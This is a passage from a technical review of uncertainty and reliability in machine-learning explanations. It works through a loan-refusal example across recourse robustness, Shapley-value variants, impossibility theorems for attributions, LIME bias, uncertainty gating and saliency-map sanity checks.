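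$$2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{T}}+\bar\epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error in solving each round. This applies to a random choice among the $T$ suggestions, or to their average if the problem is convex. The bound itself is not a probability and says nothing about models outside the list. It is also very loose. With ten models, 200 rounds and a loss between 0 and 1, it is 0.21 even if every round is solved perfectly, and getting it down to Jabbari's target of 0.005 would take about 368,000 rounds. In practice, the share of successful suggestions usually stopped improving within 100. For neural networks, the experiments used a solver that can't supply $\bar\epsilon$, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

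Jabbari's experiments also measured how much less often a successful change exists when it must work for every model. On German Credit, with 24 linear models and total change limited to two standard deviations, a successful change existed for 92.5% of applicant-model pairs. For 64.4% of applicants, every model had some successful change, but only 57.2% of applicants had one change that worked for all 24 models. The algorithm found such a change for 57.1% of applicants, and for 99.7% when the limit was raised to five standard deviations.

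Advice that satisfied the listed models often failed with other models. In another test on German Credit, 57.0% of the suggestions at the smaller budget satisfied all 24 listed models, but only 35.5% satisfied all 50 new ones. On the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the figures were 100% and 0%, even with a very large budget. Requiring all 50 models to agree is strict, since one rejection counts as failure. Even so, a lender that told applicants "all our models agree" would give them little assurance about next year's model.

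Requiring advice to satisfy several models can also affect groups unequally. With 12 decision trees on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, applicants under 40 were less likely than older ones to have a successful change within the budget. The gap was 6.7 percentage points when the advice had to satisfy one model at a time, and 29.5 points when it had to satisfy all 12.

### When the applicant acts on the advice

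Even if the lender keeps its model, the applicant may not follow the advice exactly. She might aim for a rise of £6,000 and get £5,200. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, let her choose how often the advice may fail for this reason. Their guarantee is random over the difference between the advice and what she actually does, with the model fixed. If this difference is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, the failure rate is

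$$\Delta=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert}\right)$$

where $f$ is the model's score on a scale where acceptance starts at zero, $\nabla f$ is its slope, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is exact for a linear score and an approximation for other models.

In the loan example, the applicant's score reaches the 0.50 threshold when her income rises by about £5,400, so advice to earn £6,000 more leaves a margin of about £600. If only her income varies, with a standard deviation of £1,000, the advice fails with probability $1-\Phi(0.6)$, or 27%. Advice to earn just enough to reach the threshold would fail half the time.

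Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived what a lower failure rate $r$ costs. For a linear model, the size of the change has to be

$$\lVert\delta\rVert=\frac{\sigma}{\omega}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-r)-c\bigr),\qquad c=\frac{f(x)}{\sigma\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}$$

where $\omega$ is 1 if the change goes in the direction that raises the score fastest and is smaller otherwise. For the applicant, $c$ is -5.4 and $\omega$ is 1. A failure rate of 10% then requires a rise of about £6,700, 5% requires £7,000 and 1% requires £7,700. The last improvements are the most expensive. Between 10% and 5%, each percentage point costs her about £73 of extra income, and between 5% and 1% it costs about £170.

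Experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues on real data show the same trade-off. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1, used a standard deviation of 0.1 and allowed a failure rate of 35%. For a linear model of census data, the method of Wachter and colleagues failed 46% of the time at an average cost of 0.62, while the new method failed 34% of the time at a cost of 1.56. The new method also had a lower cost than two methods designed for the worst case, but one of those, ROAR, never failed on this data, at a cost of 3.56. Pawelczyk and colleagues' description of their advice as more robust than that of both methods therefore doesn't hold for ROAR here. The advantage of the new method is that it gives an option to applicants who can't make the larger changes needed for near-certainty.

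A bigger problem is that one change often causes others. Suppose the applicant follows the safest advice in the table of retrained models and finds a job that pays £9,600 more. With her other features unchanged, the current model would score her at 0.56. But the new job resets her length of employment to zero. If that lowers her raw score by 0.3, the model scores her at 0.49 and the lender refuses her again.

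*On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) accounts for such effects by applying the model to the features that would result from an action. It calls an action robust if it succeeds for every person in a specified set around the applicant, for example everyone whose debt is within £500 of hers. This is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't involve probabilities. It requires knowing how actions change the features, which a lender can't learn from its scoring model alone.

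None of these guarantees covers whether the applicant would repay. CONFEX comes closest because it uses real outcomes, but those outcomes come from borrowers who already had the higher income. People who raise their income to get a loan may behave differently, and the lender could find out only by following applicants who acted on its advice.

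## What an uncertainty estimate cannot show: proofs and arguments

An interval shows how far an estimate is likely to be from its target quantity, but not whether that target answers the reader's question. If the lender reported the income attribution as -0.10, give or take 0.001, the applicant would probably conclude that the model relied on her income and that earning more would help. For some models and explanation methods, both conclusions are false even though the interval is correct.

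### Two exact answers to the same question

The conditional version of the Shapley value, Lundberg and Lee's original definition, averages over people who share the applicant's known values. The marginal version, which Merrick and Taly use, fills in the unknown features from other people. Sarpong and Commey note that the two generally differ unless the features are independent.

Suppose another lender uses a very simple model:

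$$\text{score}=0.60+0.12\,z_{\text{income}}$$

Here $z$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Applicants also give their length of employment on the application form, but the model does not use it. Income and length of employment follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. One applicant is 1 standard deviation below average on income and 1.5 below on length of employment. Her score is 0.48, so the lender refuses her.

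*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) shows that for a linear model, the conditional average is the score with each unknown feature set to its expected value given the known ones. If the lender knew only this applicant's length of employment, it would expect her income to be 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 standard deviations below average, which gives a score of 0.438.

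| What is known about the applicant | Average score, marginal | Average score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Income | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Length of employment | 0.600 | 0.438 |
| Both | 0.480 | 0.480 |

The marginal version attributes -0.12 to income and 0 to length of employment. In the conditional version, adding income first gives income -0.12 and length of employment 0. Adding length of employment first gives it -0.162 and income +0.042. Averaging the two orders gives -0.039 for income and -0.081 for length of employment. The conditional explanation therefore gives length of employment as the main reason for the refusal, even though the model never uses it. Neither calculation involves sampling, so a correct interval around either result would have zero width.

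A significance test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Gnasso simulated a model that ignored one feature but used another that had a correlation of 0.8 with it. The ignored feature's exact global importance was 1.28 in the conditional version and 0 in the marginal one. The conditional interval excluded zero in all 60 repetitions and the marginal interval in 5% of them, so each method was right about its own target.

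Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They treat the inputs to a program as causes of its output. Someone who types a new number into the income field leaves the other fields as they were, so the values for those fields should come from the whole population and not from people with that income. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a value instead of observing it,

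$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of how income and employment affect each other in the real world, because it concerns only what the program does with its inputs.

Aas and colleagues defend the conditional version as the best guess at the score when only some features are known, since it has the lowest expected squared error. They also show that the choice matters in practice, using a model of mortgage default with 28 features, many of them closely related, that describe customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP.

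Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that filling in features with other people's values creates unrealistic cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be meaningless. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features and created outliers by breaking the usual relationship between the first five features and the rest. An explanation counted as correct if those five had the largest attributions. The marginal version was wrong for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional version was wrong far less often.

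The experiments don't settle the dispute, because the researchers chose standards that favoured their own targets. Janzing and colleagues measured error against each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues measured it against exact conditional Shapley values. Frye and colleagues based the correct answer in their outlier test on how they had generated the data, which suits someone asking what is unusual about a case better than someone asking which inputs the model used. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, because the conditional one requires a further model of how the features are related and the marginal one relies on unrealistic inputs.

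The marginal version seems better for a refusal letter, because the applicant wants to know how the lender's model used her file, and a lender could hardly defend naming a feature that its model doesn't use. The conditional version is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the scores reflect information about an attribute such as sex, even if it is not an input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another target, the total causal effect of a feature, including its effect through other features. If staying in a job raises people's pay, length of employment would get some of the credit for income. Estimating this effect requires assumptions about cause and effect that the lender can't check with its model.

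### What exact attributions leave open

The applicant may care less about how the lender divides up her score than about what would happen if she earned more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that attributions can be useless for such questions even without estimation error. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** another name for local accuracy, the adding-up property of SHAP.
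- **Linearity:** adding two models together adds their attributions, so if a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit for its own term.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a reference point to the input. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

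The main idea of the proof applies to the loan case. Suppose the score is a sum of four terms, one for each feature, and the lender uses marginal Shapley values. The income attribution is then the applicant's income term minus the average income term. Suppose also that the income term rises by 0.09 over the next £6,000 above her income in model A, but falls by 0.09 over the same range in model B. If 10% of the reference group have incomes in that range, their average income term is 0.09 lower in model B, which lowers the overall average by 0.009. Model B can offset this by adding an average of 0.01 to the income term for the other 90%.

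Both models now have an average score of 0.60, and both give the applicant a score of 0.42 and the same four attributions, including -0.10 for income. A £6,000 rise in her income would raise her score to 0.51 under model A, enough for acceptance, but lower it to 0.33 under model B.

Suppose she reads explanations using a rule that, given these attributions, leads her to conclude with probability $p$ that a rise would help. Her conclusion is right with probability $p$ under model A and $1-p$ under model B. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the explanation and guessed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this limit for a broad range of questions about a model's behaviour near an input, including whether the model uses a feature there. An attribution of zero for debt could come from a model that ignores debt, or from one that is very sensitive to debt but whose debt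 term for this applicant happens to equal the average.

This theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about the models lenders typically train. In experiments, though, Bilodeau and colleagues also found that common methods often did little better than guessing. Some papers overstate the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey conclude from it that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, which the theorem doesn't show.

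There are several ways around the result. If the applicant knows that the model is linear and that her income is £10,000 below average, an attribution of -0.10 means that each extra £1,000 adds 0.01, so she needs £8,000 more. For a very small change in income, the slope of the model at her application gives the answer. For larger changes, the lender can run the model on altered applications. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a precisely stated question, repeated runs of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods.

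Another approach is to give up one of the two properties. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces an attribution method that is deliberately not complete, partly in response to this theorem. The theorem therefore does not apply to the method, but showing that the method is useful for a particular question still requires separate evidence.

### Later results

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) starts from the set of models that could have produced the prediction and examines whether the explanation rules any of them out in a way that tells the user something new. It finds that explanations become informative if the user can assume the model is simple or robust. In the loan case, a guarantee that the score never falls as income rises would rule out model B. The applicant would then know that a rise in income can't lower her score, but not how large a rise she needs.

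*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a similar result for counterfactuals. Suppose the applicant knows only that the model is continuous, that it refused her, and that it would accept her with £6,000 more. Continuous functions can pass through any finite number of points, so these facts put no limit on the scores of other applicants. A counterfactual can be informative if it is stable, meaning that nearby applications get the same decision.

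By this standard, it isn't enough for the lender to promise that a further rise in income will never undo the acceptance. That promise covers only applications identical to the counterfactual except for a higher income, and a randomly chosen person's application is almost never like that. But those are the applications that matter to this applicant, so the promise could be valuable to her even though it doesn't meet the formal standard.

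Stability can also conflict with useful advice. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no single attribution method can always point to a change that would help while always varying gradually from one input to the next. Suppose a lender accepts loans of up to 20 months or at least 40 months, and applicants can change their request by up to 10 months. Someone who asks for 25 months should ask for a shorter loan, and someone who asks for 35 should ask for a longer one. An attribution that moves gradually from negative to positive between them must pass through zero, where it gives no direction. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing several attributions for one case, such as "shorter or longer would both work". Large differences between the explanations of similar applicants are therefore not always a fault.

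Caraker and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to rankings of global importance. They prove that if features are correlated and equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, no ranking can at once match every model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. The reason is that if one model relies more on income and another more on length of employment, a single ranking of the two must be wrong about one of the models. A computer check has confirmed the proof. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

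Their solution is to average the importances over many models and report a tie where the order remains unclear. The number of models needed is about

$$M=\frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between two features and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. With a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the lender would need 68 models to reduce the chance of a wrong order to about 5%. If the gap is zero, no number of models is enough, and a tie is the right answer.

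Caraker and colleagues call the ranking of correlated features a coin flip, but that description is accurate only if the features are interchangeable. If income is much more useful than length of employment, nearly every model may rank income first even though the two are correlated.

### Bias that more sampling leaves in place

LIME has a further problem because it fits a straight line to a model that may be curved. Suppose that changing an applicant's income by $t$ thousand pounds changes the score by

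$$-0.01\,t+0.0002\,t^3$$

At her present income the slope is -0.01, so a small rise would lower her score. If the incomes of LIME's altered copies, after weighting, follow a bell curve around hers with standard deviation $s$, the fitted slope approaches

$$-0.01+3\times0.0002\times s^2$$

With $s=5$, or £5,000, this is +0.005. The explanation has the wrong sign for small changes, and more copies only make the lender more certain of that sign. With 10,000 copies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.006. Slack and colleagues described this gap between precision and fit.

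Narrowing the neighbourhood to £2,000 gives a slope of -0.0076, which has the right sign but describes only small changes in income. In a model built from decision trees, the score is flat between splits, so a very narrow neighbourhood would often give a slope of exactly zero. The lender has to decide what size of change the explanation should describe, because that choice does not follow from any interval.

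### The case for models that need no explainer

Frye and colleagues point out that someone can also build a model to mislead the method that explains it. Even without deliberate deception, the people giving and receiving an explanation may want different things. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk, describes the argument that a company has little incentive to give the real reason for refusing a loan, because applicants could use it to make minimal changes and get a different result.

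Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for avoiding these problems altogether in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some cases, and users can't easily tell which. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on data with meaningful features, such as credit histories, so lenders could use them instead.

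The first part of this argument applies more strongly to LIME than to exact Shapley values. LIME's line is a simplified copy of the model and can be wrong about it. An exact Shapley value is a true statement about the model, but readers may take it as an answer to a different question. A readable model helps with that problem too. If the lender used a short formula and published it, the applicant could enter a higher income, see the new score, and know whether she was dealing with model A or model B.

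Even with a readable model, saying that income counted "most" against her requires choosing a reference group. The coefficients also depend on the training data. In an ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of $\rho$ between them multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, compared with uncorrelated features. With a correlation of 0.9, this factor is 2.3. If income and length of employment are that closely related, fitting the model to a new sample of borrowers could shift much of the weight from one to the other while hardly changing the scores. Lasso, a popular method for limiting the number of features in a linear model, tends to keep one of two closely related features and drop the other, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

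Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models trained on the same data and found that explanations agreed perfectly within a class (correlation 1.000) but often disagreed between classes, such as trees and linear models. Neural networks were a partial exception because they also varied considerably among themselves. A lender that chooses a linear model because it is readable therefore also influences which reasons its applicants receive.

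These limits matter if the lender claims that income is a stable predictor of repayment, or that the reasons will be the same under next year's model. They don't make the explanation of this refusal uncertain, because the published formula produced the score. Rudin's argument holds up well for explaining such decisions wherever a readable model is accurate enough.

### Why partial error bars may still be worth having

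Many lenders will keep using complex models and will have to decide whether to report an interval that covers only some of the uncertainty. Slack and colleagues give an example from the COMPAS records in which LIME produced contradictory attributions for the same defendant with 100 and 2,000 perturbations. The Bayesian intervals overlapped at 100 perturbations, so the leading feature was still unclear, but at 2,000 they were narrow enough to identify one. These intervals covered only the uncertainty from sampling, but without them, a user who saw the first set of attributions would have had no warning that the leading feature was uncertain.

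A partial interval is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance, because a narrow one rules out only one source of error. If sampling error alone can reverse the order of income and length of employment, the lender already has reason not to rank them, whatever retraining or another reference group would show.

The main objection is that readers may take a narrow interval to mean that the whole explanation is reliable. The lender can reduce this risk by stating what the interval covers. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For the original applicant, a short version might read: "Income contributed -0.10, with a 95% interval from -0.14 to -0.06 that covers sampling error only. This is a marginal Shapley value, with all applicants as the comparison group. It does not predict the effect of a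 higher income."

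## Benchmark experiments: whether reported uncertainty identifies wrong explanations

A lender would like reported uncertainty to help identify wrong explanations, which requires uncertain explanations to be wrong more often than certain ones. Testing this requires knowing which explanations are wrong. Researchers rarely know this for a complex model, so they use a substitute standard, such as whether an explanation stays much the same after a small change to the input, or whether hiding the features it lists changes the model's score. A good result then shows only that uncertainty predicted which explanations would fail that standard.

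### Tests of faithfulness that contradict each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when it sees only the features that the explanation names, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model sees everything except those features, so a large drop is good. Infidelity applies to attributions $\phi$. It changes the input $x$ by a random amount $I$ and compares the change in the score $s$ that the attributions predict with the real one:

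$$\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Suppose a lender's model uses three features, and income and length of employment carry nearly the same information.

| Features the model sees | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Length of employment and debt | 0.85 |
| Income and length of employment | 0.65 |

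One explanation names income and another names debt. The income explanation does better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better (0.30 against 0.50). The debt explanation does better on comprehensiveness, where a larger drop is better (0.25 against 0.05), because the model can rely on length of employment when income is missing.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is simply mistaken. The general requirement of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, so researchers have to make them based on what the explanation is for. A finding that uncertainty predicts faithfulness therefore holds for the test the researchers used and may not hold for another.

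### Uncertain predictions and unstable explanations

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a cheap alarm. They used epistemic uncertainty in the *prediction* to warn that an explanation would be unreliable, before anyone computed the explanation. For a model with several members $f_m$, this is the variance of their predictions:

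$$U(x)=\mathrm{Var}_m\bigl[f_m(x)\bigr]$$

A random forest of 100 trees provides an uncertainty estimate with almost no extra computation. For a neural network, the researchers ran the model 50 times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. For logistic regression, they trained 20 models on resampled data. They also tested two gradient-boosting models, which add up many small trees. Neither had an uncertainty estimate of its own that took little computation, so the researchers used the uncertainty of a separate random forest.

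The four datasets described wines, dry beans, rice grains and *E. coli* proteins. The explanation methods were SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The main standard was stability, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two explanations rank the features in the same order and -1 if the order is reversed.

In the first experiment, the researchers explained up to 100 cases per dataset, disturbed the inputs and explained them again. They used three to seven strengths of each disturbance, averaged $\tau$ and the uncertainty at each strength, and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation was below -0.6 in nearly all combinations of data, model and method. It was often weaker when they shuffled feature values between cases and for the protein data, which had only 51 test cases. It was -1.0 for both methods they tried on photographs of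 tomato leaves.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because they describe averages at a few noise levels, not individual explanations. More noise tends to make a model less certain and change its explanations more, so the two averages would be correlated even if uncertainty couldn't identify a single bad explanation. One of the deliberate attacks on the neural network was tested at only three strengths, and three points in random order have a one in six chance of giving a correlation of -1.

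The next experiment compared different cases under the same noise, which is closer to what a lender needs. The researchers divided the test cases of the three larger datasets into thirds by uncertainty and took 50 cases from each. SHAP explanations of the forest's predictions were most stable for the most certain third, slightly less stable for the middle third and much less stable for the most uncertain third. This held at all three noise levels on all three datasets.

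They then tried withholding explanations for uncertain cases. They took 500 test cases per dataset at ten noise levels and called an explanation stable if its $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The table shows the effect of keeping only the more certain half. The shares of stable explanations before withholding follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Data | Stable share, forest | Average $\tau$, forest with TreeSHAP | Average $\tau$, neural network with LIME |
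|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% → 73.5% | 0.740 → 0.777 | 0.747 → 0.725 |
| Dry beans | 81% → 99.6% | 0.821 → 0.937 | 0.635 → 0.692 |
| Rice | 88% → 100% | 0.879 → 0.965 | 0.751 → 0.811 |

The alarm worked well on the bean and rice datasets, but withholding every unstable explanation on rice also meant withholding 43% of the stable ones. On the wine dataset, stability rose only slightly for the forest model and fell for the neural network with LIME. Mikriukov and colleagues write that filtering does not degrade quality, but it did in that last case.

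They trace the difference to how much uncertainty varies between cases. Its standard deviation divided by its mean was 1.57 for the forest on beans and 1.44 on rice, but only 0.50 on wine. If a model is about equally unsure in every case, its uncertainty can't separate good explanations from bad ones. A lender could check this ratio before relying on uncertainty to flag bad explanations. The pooled results probably also overstate how well the method works a little, since some of the gain comes from recognising which inputs had more noise.

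Withholding explanations saves computing. If an uncertainty estimate takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the lender withholds a share $\nu$ of explanations, the cost relative to explaining everyone is

$$q=\frac md+(1-\nu)$$

With 50 runs for the uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and half the explanations withheld, the cost falls to 51%.

But a lender that must give every refused applicant a reason can't withhold half of its explanations, and the alarm would often flag close decisions. If each tree in a forest voted yes or no and a share $p$ voted yes, the variance across trees would be $p(1-p)$. That is 0.24 for the applicant who scored 0.42 and 0.05 for someone who scored 0.95. The applicant who just missed the threshold, and could perhaps change the outcome, would therefore be among the first to lose her explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain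 cases to a slower, more thorough method. This would suit a lender better, but their experiments measured only withholding.

In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose using aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty. When aleatoric uncertainty is high, they would show a counterfactual, because people with similar files have different outcomes and one is likely to be close by. They would show attributions when it is low. If epistemic uncertainty is high, they would reject the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training data for such cases.

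On ten datasets, researchers compared aleatoric uncertainty with how sharply SHAP values changed between a case and 30 artificial neighbours. The rank correlation ranged from -0.31 to 0.68, depending on both the data and the formula for uncertainty. On one dataset of sonar signals, three formulas gave -0.15, 0.05 and 0.22. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised one correlation for wine from -0.31 to 0.52, but lowered one for iris flowers from 0.56 to 0.17. The support for rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high came from individual examples, such as a glass sample unlike anything in the training data. Using uncertainty to choose the type of explanation is sensible, but because the correlations vary so much, a lender would have to test its own formula on its own data.

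### Whether the uncertain explanations were also unfaithful

An explanation method that cited debt as the reason for every applicant's decision would be perfectly stable, so stability can't be the only standard. Mikriukov and colleagues ran two further tests of whether low uncertainty is associated with faithfulness.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the top one to five features in each SHAP explanation with typical values and measured the squared change in the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement). The change was much larger for cases with low uncertainty. They concluded that the top features were the ones that mattered in these cases, but not in the uncertain ones.

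The experiment could have come out the same way even if every explanation were correct, because uncertain cases are often close calls with small contributions. Suppose two applicants both have exactly correct explanations. For one, income lowers the log-odds by 3 and debt lowers them by 1. For the other, a close call, income lowers them by 0.15 and debt by 0.05. Replacing income produces a squared change of 9 for the first applicant and 0.02 for the second, although both explanations named the right feature. A better test would remove other features from the same case and check whether the named ones had a larger effect.

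The second test added columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the models and measured how much of the total attribution went to the original features. Explanations of uncertain cases attributed more to the random columns. The problem may lie in the models rather than the explanations, because a model trained on random columns may use them for some cases, and a faithful explanation would then have to include them. Together, the two tests make a link between uncertainty and faithfulness plausible but do not establish it.

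Explanations that researchers know to be false are a useful starting point. In *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos used an existing attack on LIME and SHAP. In this attack, a biased model discriminates against real people but gives harmless answers when it detects the artificial inputs that these methods generate, so the explanation hides the bias.

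To detect this, Tang and colleagues reduced each explanation to one number. They revealed the features to the model in order of importance and added up the squared gaps between its score so far and its final score:

$$V=\sum_{m=1}^{d}\bigl[f(x)-\nu_m(x)\bigr]^2$$

Here $\nu_m(x)$ is the model's average output when it knows only the top $m$ features. Each explanation was rerun 20 times, and the variance of $V$ was compared between attacked and unbiased models. On the COMPAS records, the variance was higher for the attacked model by 0.499 with LIME and 0.075 with SHAP. On German Credit, it was higher by 6.053 with LIME and 0.109 with SHAP. The 95% intervals for all four differences excluded zero.

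Variation did accompany false explanations in this case, probably because the attacked model switches abruptly between two kinds of behaviour. Explanations of a model that had not been attacked might vary in the same way if its behaviour also changed abruptly. The other experiment was less demanding. Giving LIME less background data, or SHAP fewer samples, widened the 95% range of $V$. This confirms that the measure responds to sampling noise, as it should, but not that it can identify a wrong explanation.

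### Large attributions and small variances

In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran the same explanation 100 times for each of 100 cases and correlated the features' attributions with their variation between runs. The average correlation was 0.128 on medical records of diabetes and 0.0104 on artificial data with 100 features. In these tests, the size of an attribution was almost unrelated to its sampling error, so an applicant can't assume that the largest attribution is the best established, and a lender can't leave out intervals for its main reasons just because their attributions are large.

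This result could be weakened by the paper's formula, which uses the attribution itself, not its absolute value. For example, attributions of -0.10, 0 and +0.10 have zero correlation with errors of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, even though the two large attributions are much more precise. If Madaan and colleagues kept the signs, they may have missed a pattern like this.

Sampling error also differed greatly between cases. With LIME, about 69% of the diabetes cases and 28% of the artificial ones had almost no sampling error. The error was larger on average for more complex models.

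Chiaburu and colleagues examined how noise in the input or the model's weights spreads into the explanation. The empirical approach adds random noise many times and recomputes the explanation. The analytical approach measures how quickly the explanation changes with each input, collects these slopes in a matrix $J$ and calculates

$$\mathrm{Var}(e)\approx\sigma^2JJ^{\top}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. They compared the two for five explanation methods, on ten images of digits and ten cars whose fuel consumption a network had to predict.

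The two approaches agreed for every method when noise was added to the last layer's weights, but with noise in the input, the results depended on the method. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the effect, behaved as the formula predicted on both datasets. For the digits, the explanations that used gradients (the slopes of the model's output) varied by about the same amount however small the noise was, although the formula predicted that the variation would vanish. For the cars, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation had zero variance for small noise under both approaches.

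The analytical approach reports zero uncertainty for the cars because their network consists of linear pieces, and the slope doesn't change within a piece. For example, a lender's score might rise by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income up to £30,000 and stay flat after that. An applicant reports £29,000, and the error in that figure has a standard deviation of £1,000. The analytical approach uses only the slope around £29,000, so it reports no uncertainty. But there is a 16% chance that her real income is above £30,000, where the slope is zero, so the true standard deviation of the slope is 0.0037.

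Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that users might report uncertainty confidently if the two approaches agree, and treat a large difference as a warning. This comparison is a useful check on the calculation, but it can't establish that an explanation is correct, because both approaches can give zero uncertainty for a wrong explanation.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation shows that a small variance can be misleading. It traces a network's output back to the pixels of an image, as an ordinary gradient does, but discards negative signals along the way. The resulting pictures have clear outlines and look convincing.

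Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, trained networks that give varying answers, for example by training several copies from different random starting points. They explained the same input under each version and calculated the explanations' coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). They compared guided backpropagation with Integrated Gradients on small photographs and pictures of faces, and with LIME on Californian house prices. Guided backpropagation's explanations varied less and highlighted more of the pixels that looked relevant. They concluded that it could produce "useful and highly confident explanation distributions".

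They also tested quality by deleting the highlighted pixels, which should lower the model's score quickly, and by restoring them to a noisy image, which should raise it quickly. With an ensemble of networks, guided backpropagation did better than Integrated Gradients on deletion for eight of the ten types of photograph. It did better on restoration for four types, worse for three and equally well for three. For faces, Integrated Gradients did better on restoration for all eight expressions, while guided backpropagation did better on deletion for six. The method with the lower uncertainty was therefore not clearly better.

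In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so an explanation of what it had learned should have changed completely. Ordinary gradients did change, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture throughout, on every network and dataset they tried.

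In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network to memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise its shape. The researchers compared such methods to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

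An edge detector would do perfectly in a test of variation between models. If an explanation depends only on the image $x$ and not on the model $f$, then

$$e(x,f)=h(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Var}_f\bigl[e(x,f)\bigr]=0$$

Low variance can mean that all the models rely on the same pixels, or that the explanation method's output barely depends on the models. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did not run a randomisation test, so we can't tell from their results which is the case.

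Some evidence favours guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. When an image has only one object, a method that outlines the object will look right whether or not it uses the model. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation's output varied when they changed the last layer's weights. But they measured the output's raw size, and changing those weights may make the whole map stronger or weaker without moving the highlights.

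The claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model is therefore too strong, but a randomisation test is still worthwhile, and a lender can run one cheaply. It would shuffle the repayment records, train a new model on them and explain the same application again. If the explanation still gave income a value of about -0.10, the steadiness of that figure would be no reason to trust it.

### What agreement between methods is worth

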